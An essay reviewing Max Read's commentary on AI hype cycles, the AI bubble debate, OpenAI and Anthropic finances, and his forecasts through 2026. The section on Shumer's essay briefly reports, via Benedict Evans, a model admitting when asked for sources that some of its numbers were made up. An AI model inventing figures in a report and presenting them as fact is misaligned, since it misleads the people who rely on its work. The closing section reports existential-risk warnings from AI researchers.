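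The advertising part of the first future came true, but without a feed. By April 2026, Interactive Brokers' *The 2026 IPO Bottleneck Breaks* (2026) cited "OpenAI's new ad model" as an example of a clear path to profitability. Read was therefore right in 2025 that Simo's appointment pointed to advertising. Ads also suit a chatbot better than a video generator because, by Sacra's estimate, video needs roughly 100 times as much computing as text. Having ads doesn't show how much they earn, or whether anyone can make money from an AI girlfriend.

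The computer scientist Cal Newport drew a stronger conclusion from the Sora launch in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* He contrasted Altman's 2021 prediction that software would do more and more of the work people do with OpenAI's new bet on selling ads against "slop", or low-quality AI material made in bulk. OpenAI has since closed the Sora app and moved the app's chips to software that does people's work, which weakens his contrast.

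Read noticed the same change in February 2026. He said Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes software on request, and Claude Cowork, its general-purpose counterpart, were the first LLM products to attract wide attention whose most obvious use was not making more slop. He had Claude Code build a small tool for assembling his weekly roundups, which he expected to save him about ten minutes a week. His account of dependence fits such products badly, because an employer who pays for a coding tool wants finished code and doesn't care how long the programmer spends chatting with it.

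### Whether AI is a bubble

A bubble is a period in which investment and prices run far ahead of the profits that could justify them. In September 2025 Read discussed an AI bubble with the writer John Ganz, who publishes the newsletter Unpopular Front. In a note published with the recording, Read promised a discussion of what the "A.I. Bubble" is and "whether it might be bursting", and Ganz put the word "popping" in quotation marks in *Talking to Max Read about Epstein, the A.I. Bubble*, so neither phrase commits anyone to a forecast.

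Read has no valuation model. His essays explain why investors wanted a new story when interest rates rose and why a product like Sora loses money, but not what OpenAI is worth or how much profit would justify its spending. In April and May 2026, when three companies at the centre of the boom were preparing to go public, the post titles on Read's Substack page were about thrillers, Hungary, "Muskism" and AI art, not valuations, share offerings or data centres. This is consistent with his old argument that critics of crypto shouldn't have to bet, and he also rejects the idea that a market crash would prove the sceptics right. A rise or fall in share prices is therefore very weak evidence of whether he is right.

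Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, does make the bet. He was among the first to call AI a bubble, and he bases his argument on the companies' finances. He defended it against Jon Bateman, who hosts a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, in *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025). The following July he made it again at great length in *The OpenAI Bubble*.

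Futurism reported that OpenAI lost $12 billion in a single quarter of 2025, nearly as much as the revenue it expected for the whole year, while planning to spend well over $1 trillion over several years. In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had raised its revenue forecasts and also predicted "$111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030". Anyone can check whether an argument based on such numbers is wrong, which is its main advantage over Read's. But private companies disclose little, and the numbers change fast.

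Some of the evidence goes against the bubble case. In May 2026, nbaradar saved a Wall Street Journal headline in *Link Intake* that said "mind-blowing growth" was about to give Anthropic its first profitable quarter, and AI Directory relayed similar news from the Financial Times. One good quarter wouldn't make up for years of losses, but it would be hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can sell language models at a profit.

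How much the companies earn on each customer depends heavily on how the customer pays. Social Capital's *What I Read This Week*, an investors' newsletter, reported in June 2026 that running a model costs OpenAI and Anthropic about a quarter of the list price they charge developers, who pay by the amount of text. Subscribers pay a flat fee, and by the same estimate, someone who uses the $200 ChatGPT plan to its limit costs OpenAI about $3,500 a month, a loss of $3,300. If a light user on that plan cost $50 a month, OpenAI would need 22 of them to offset one heavy user. Read's objection to Sora also applies to flat-fee plans, because every additional request costs money and coding agents can keep working for hours.

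Investors have mostly accepted the risk. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, a month after investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. By June both companies had filed confidentially to go public, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX Move Toward Record‑Sized IPOs*. Public versions of those filings would give outsiders much better financial accounts. Elon Musk's SpaceX went public first, at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, and Fortune reported that the research firm Morningstar considered it overvalued by half. Read never makes that kind of claim about a company's valuation.

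By then some commentators had changed their minds about what sort of bubble AI might be. The journalist Derek Thompson had been convinced in 2025 that it was becoming one of the biggest bubbles in the history of capitalism, but the rise of AI agents had begun to make him doubt it, according to The Ringer's *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (2026). His guest, the investor Paul Kedrosky, was surer than ever that it was a bubble, and the two compared AI with the transcontinental railroads. Platformer's *We may now know what kind of AI bubble this is* likewise advised readers to "think railroads, not crypto". The comparison is useful because railway investors could lose everything on lines that trains went on using for a century. Read made much the same distinction about web3, between a technology's merit and its success.

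Investors were nervous by the autumn of 2026. In Other News' *#051* (2026) linked to reports that Chinese AI shares had fallen. AI For Humans' *Is This The "AI Bubble" Finally Popping?* (2026) reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $500 billion in value within hours on October 29, its worst day ever. The newsletter's view was that investors had put too much into AI and that this was a good thing.

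The companies at the centre of the boom also depend on one another. In September 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI to help it build data centres full of Nvidia's chips. IEEE ComSoc described the arrangement, in which Oracle builds the sites, as a circular economy that could come under pressure if any one company faltered. That risk is a good reason to study the companies' finances as Zitron does, though it does not mean a crash will happen.

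Economists have not agreed on what the boom amounts to. In October 2025 Jason Furman of Harvard said the boom was hard to quantify but that "there's something enormous going on here", according to the summary of *Is the A.I. Boom Just Vibes?* (2025).

A year later Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, was less impressed. In Other News quoted him as saying that generative AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". This matters for OpenAI and Anthropic because their revenue comes from other companies, which will not keep paying more each year for something that earns them nothing. Slok's claim is less of a problem for Read, who suggested in February 2026 that AI's largest effects might be social and political and might not show up in economic statistics at all. He may be right, but social and political effects won't repay investors.

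## How expectations of AI have risen and fallen since 2022

Read has written two histories of the AI debate, *The AI backlash backlash* in March 2025 and *A.I.'s pandemic moment* in February 2026. *A.I.'s pandemic moment* describes one long hype cycle that began with ChatGPT in 2022 and several shorter ones within it, which Read calls epicycles. In ancient astronomy, an epicycle was a small circle on which a planet moved as the circle itself travelled around a larger one. Astronomers could add circles whenever a planet strayed from its predicted path, so the word also came to stand for a theory that can be made to fit anything. One could suspect the same of Read's chronology, though he did use it to make a forecast.

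### Three rises and two falls

The first rise lasted through most of 2023. Read remembers the loudest voices promising or threatening imminent upheaval, and quotes a claim that AI would "nuke the bottom third of performers in jobs done on computers" within 24 months. A backlash followed when the shortest deadlines passed and many of the AI products people encountered were bad. AI came to stand for an overgrown technology industry, and critics attacked people in creative fields who admitted using it. Read also calls the AI features in Google Search and Apple's notifications duds, and guesses that the most common use of ChatGPT had been cheating on homework.

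Opinion turned again in early 2025. Read cited the columns by Newton, Silver and Klein, Roose's complaint about the "social penalty" for taking AGI seriously, and his own impression that more people who disliked the technology industry were defending the use of AI. He wouldn't yet call this a new hype cycle. A year later he did call it one, and he put its low point in late summer 2025, when GPT-5 came out.

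He mentions that low in only a single clause, but others noticed it too. In *"AI" skepticism went mainstream this week* (2025), Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter hostile to the industry, collected headlines from one week in August that called AI a "mass delusion event" and "a big nothing". According to the Online Journalism Awards' *Hype Correction*, MIT Technology Review produced a package of articles on the "hype correction", its term for a resetting of expectations.

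Expectations rose a third time that winter with agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Read mentions GPT-5.2's test results and Moltbook, a copy of Reddit for bots only, but mostly credits the spread of Claude Code and Claude Cowork. He quotes Derek Thompson's prediction that within two years AI would be the "home screen" of a very large share of white-collar workers. He also mentions a long New Yorker profile of Anthropic and a Times interview with Amodei.

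Nearly all of this evidence comes from posts and columns. Read calls himself a "professional assessor of vibes". Posts show what people who post about AI are thinking, but they are a poor guide to everyone else. He also doesn't count anything, so a reader can't tell whether the excitement of 2026 was greater than that of 2023 or only more recent.

Share prices can fall when expectations of AI are high as well as when they are low, so a single line going up and down doesn't fully describe the period. The technology analyst Benedict Evans reported that in February 2026 software shares had crashed and investors were selling out of other industries, most recently property services, for fear that AI would ruin them. These investors had very high expectations of AI, but they also worried that the $650 billion the four biggest platform companies planned to invest that year would not pay off. Evans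 (2026) saw "elements of both a bubble and a crash at once". At the end of the month, a report on AI from a firm called Citrini caused stocks to fall sharply again, and Read (2026) gave it a large part of his weekly roundup, *What I'm reading about A.I. economic doom and Trump's War on Iran*.

### Matt Shumer's essay

In the second week of February 2026, an AI entrepreneur named Matt Shumer posted an essay on X called "Something Big Is Happening", which got 75 million views by X's count. He believed AI had reached a point like February 2020, when most people were ignoring talk of a virus overseas, and offices and schools then closed within about three weeks. He thought nothing done on a computer was safe "in the medium term".

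The essay's popularity surprised Read, who found almost nothing in it that a thousand LinkedIn posts hadn't already contained. He described the prose as largely AI-generated and recalled that Shumer had last attracted this much attention with fraudulent claims about a model. He thought the essay spread because people on X were in the mood for a frightening essay and this one was available. He also quoted the journalist John Herrman, who thought Shumer had put the AI world's accumulated excitement and despair into a form outsiders could share.

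Read says he has neither the interest nor the ability to address whether Shumer was right, except to advise against changing your career or finances because of a post on X. That is good advice, but most of those readers would have wanted someone to answer the claim about jobs. Shumer's record is a reason to check what he says, but it doesn't prove him wrong.

Evans did answer it. He had joined an investment bank in the spring of 1999 and recognized the mood, in which people felt that everything already worked and doubters should give in. He agreed that the new models were a step change for software engineers, who could now make a prototype in an afternoon. But a model that had built a website might then fail to put a red box inside a green one, and a model that described how computers had changed auditing might respond, when asked for sources, that some of its numbers were made up. Evans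 also argued that jobs are often harder to automate than they look to an engineer in Silicon Valley. This second argument is stronger, because particular errors tend to disappear as models improve, but a model that passes the bar exam without a mistake still isn't doing everything a lawyer does.

Read was more interested in the metaphor. A year earlier, enthusiasts had been asking one another whether they could "feel the A.G.I.", and now they were comparing AI to the pandemic, which everybody had lived through and which had left the world worse but recognizable. Read took the popularity of the comparison as an admission that "the range of credible futures is narrowing".

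The reading is ingenious, but Shumer's words count against it. He wrote that AI would be "much, much bigger than Covid", and he chose February 2020 because of how suddenly everything changed afterwards. This resembles the single moment of transformation that Read dislikes in talk about AGI. Read partly concedes this, saying the essay suffers from "some of the same urgent thinking".

### Whether using AI makes people more sceptical

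In March 2025 Read had hoped that regular use would demystify AI, as people learned its specific and consistent faults and came to see it as an impressive but flawed technology rather than an "unchallengeable godhead". He already used it to transcribe audio and find words on the tip of his tongue. He accepted that people might be wrong about how much time AI saved them, but thought that hype depends on whether they feel it is useful.

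Evans is roughly the kind of user Read had in mind, someone who admires the software and can list what goes wrong with it. Read's own experience went the other way, and using Claude Code raised his opinion of it. He could not really program, and after it built his roundup tool he called it "extremely cool and impressive" and found that a backlog of ideas for small programs had become possible. The people who grieved for GPT-4o had also used it a great deal.

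His argument also depends on the faults staying consistent. Someone who learned in 2023 what chatbots couldn't do would have been badly misinformed by 2026. Most of the debate about AI is about the next model, which people have no experience of, however well they know the one they use.

### Convergence and the missing day of judgment

Read compares the debate to a pendulum that swings less widely each time. He thinks it is settling towards a conventional view that language models are intelligent in some functional sense but not conscious, and "transformative but not apocalyptic". Fewer people dismissed AI as a scam on the level of NFTs, the digital collectibles of the crypto boom, and fewer talked about a singularity. The open questions were what kind of intelligence the models had, and what kind of transformation they would bring, how and when.

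Some support for this appeared later in the year. In an article that Read quotes in April, the novelist Stephen Marche called AI a disruptive tool and rejected both the idea that it would end the world and the idea that it would fix everything, which is nearly how Read puts it. In October, Newton and Roose started a podcast with NPR that promised "considered uncertainty" between panic and hype, according to a listing by Newsroom America.

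Unlike a pendulum left to settle, though, the AI debate gets another push from every stronger model. People can also agree that AI is "transformative" and still expect completely different things, because the word covers anything from a better spreadsheet to the end of office work. And daily use of a chatbot can show that it is useful, but not whether a much more capable system would be safe.

Read also expects no event to settle the matter. Sceptics have been waiting for a market crash that exposes AI as a sham, and believers for the singularity. (In recommending a profile of Zitron, Longreads attributes part of his appeal to the "seductive promise of some great comeuppance for the industry".) Read compares AI with deindustrialization and the internet, which took decades and never reached a point when everyone had to apologize for their earlier claims. He thinks their clearest effects were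 social and political.

The dot-com crash supports what he says about markets. Evans remembers investors going from unquestioning optimism to unquestioning pessimism, and quotes his former boss Marc Andreessen as saying, 20 years later, that all the failed ideas of that bubble would work now. Investors lost money in the crash, but it didn't show how much the internet would matter.

History is much less help in predicting a singularity. People who expect one think AI will be the first technology to improve itself, so it doesn't trouble them that deindustrialization and the spread of the web never led to anything similar. Read chose those two comparisons, and because both processes were slow, they unsurprisingly suggest that AI will be slow too. Evans points out that the early internet mostly didn't destroy other industries, whereas the obvious use of AI is to cut costs and make some companies'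 products unnecessary. On that account, deindustrialization is the closer and more worrying match of the two.

### "A big deal within a bigger deal"

Two essays from Read's last weeks on Substack apply this way of thinking to particular institutions. *Is ubiquitous A.I. writing "inevitable"?*, published in early April 2026, covers a series of scandals about writers using AI. The publisher Hachette cancelled the novel *Shy Girl* on suspicion that parts of it were AI-generated. The New York Times dropped a freelancer whose AI-assisted book review contained elements of one in the Guardian. An editor at Fortune had written more than 600 stories since July 2025, many of them with AI, and AI-assisted stories brought in nearly 20 percent of the magazine's web traffic in the second half of that year.

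After 17 years in digital media, Read found all of this familiar. Blogs and Facebook's news feed had rewarded speed and volume long before ChatGPT, and had produced plenty of plagiarism and hack work. The technology reporter Alex Heath has an AI agent write his first drafts and says he now spends 30 to 40 percent less time writing. Read thought Heath had reinvented the rewrite desk, where newspaper staff used to turn reporters' notes into articles. Read called AI "a big deal within a bigger deal". He thought AI-generated text was inevitable "precisely because it's not revolutionary", and only in the sense that it follows from the system that came before it.

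This argument is useful for anyone deciding what to do about slop, because if the feeds are the problem, rules about AI will not fix it. But a publisher who wanted more articles in 2012 still had to pay someone to write them, which limited how bad things could get. AI removes most of that cost. The argument also comes from a trade that Read already considered degraded, and it doesn't apply easily to medicine or mathematics, where people reward accuracy.

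A month later, in *'The Drama' and the microgenerational digital divide*, Read turned to schools. He was responding to a bill in Congress that would fund "AI literacy", and to a New Yorker writer whose third-grade son had brought home a certificate in AI for playing a computer game made in partnership with Amazon. Read called this the "forklift model", because it treats AI as a dangerous machine that students need a licence to operate. He objected that people work a chatbot by reading and writing, so the best preparation is a general education in subjects such as literature, philosophy and statistics. His evidence, which he called "exceedingly anecdotal", came from one New York financier quoted in the Financial Times. The first "true AI natives" among the financier's summer interns had seemed brilliant until senior colleagues questioned them, and the firm began to hire more humanities students.

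He then decided that "forklift model" was a poor name, because a forklift licence makes a worker more valuable. Read had come to think that AI literacy programmes prepare students for a world in which their labour is worth less, since production no longer strictly needs what they learned at school. In February he had suggested that people were paying too much attention to productivity and jobs and might be missing larger effects elsewhere, but by May the falling value of labour was central to his argument. This is the clearest change in his view during 2026. It brings him closer to Shumer than his tone suggests, although he gives no date and no estimate of how many jobs are at risk.

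### How his forecasts turned out

In March 2025 Read wrote that evidence was growing that "progress on improving capability is slowing", and that the length and confident tone of Deep Research's reports made this hard to notice. He was wrong, as his own remarks about AI's advances in February 2026 show. Even Evans, who distrusted the excitement, saw a step change in what the new models could do for programmers. An authoritative style can hide weaknesses in a report, but not in code that fails to run. When Read reprinted his 2025 chronology in the February essay, he left out the sentence about slowing.

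Read's next forecast was more specific. He expected the excitement over Claude Cowork to "bottom out later this year or early next", as people got used to agents and discovered their practical limits through extended use. By the summer users had found at least one limit, the cost. In *Separating AI Hype from Reality* (2026), SMACNA, a trade association of sheet-metal and air-conditioning contractors, recalled that in April everyone was pushing to use as many tokens as possible (tokens are the units of text by which AI companies bill). When the bills arrived in May and June, people started talking about how expensive tokens were. By July they were discussing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, after a Chinese one came close to the best American systems.

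One trade column is weak evidence, and the people in it were looking for cheaper AI, which doesn't mean they had lost faith in it. Investors were also nervous in October, but none of this resembles August 2025, when journalists wondered whether AI amounted to anything at all. As of early December 2026, the trough Read forecast has not arrived, though it has until early 2027 to do so. He never said how to recognize a trough, so he could probably claim he was right after a bad month for technology shares.

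Read was most clearly wrong about talk of existential danger, which he had expected since 2023 to decrease. In February 2026 he wrote that "you hear less often about an existential singularity". Amodei had made a similar observation that January in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that worries about AI risk had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and that opportunity was now driving many political decisions. But Amodei was complaining about the change. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's conclusion that "humanity needs to wake up", and Read named him as one of the remaining true believers.

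On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views, twice the figure Read had given for Shumer's essay. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. Newport quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and saying that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. According to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes the newsletter Import AI, about 1,337 employees of AI companies, some of them senior, also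 asked the American government to help pace AI progress. Clark was by then writing about what would happen to the economy "as we get deeper into the singularity".

All this is also hard to reconcile with convergence. Newport responded in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot create superintelligent AI. He and Hubinger disagree about one of the big early questions, which Read had thought was close to settled. Newport also recalled a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That is a fair reason to distrust Coxon's timing, and Read gives the same reason for distrusting insiders generally. But a missed deadline is weak evidence about whether the danger is real.

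Read's old explanation, that frightening talk advertises the product, also does not fit this episode very well. Coxon had left both companies and was attacking them, and few customers would find it reassuring that Anthropic had no plan. Read's narrower 2023 prediction, that investors and executives would mostly stop talking this way, has been more accurate, since the September warnings came largely from researchers, with Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the obvious exception.
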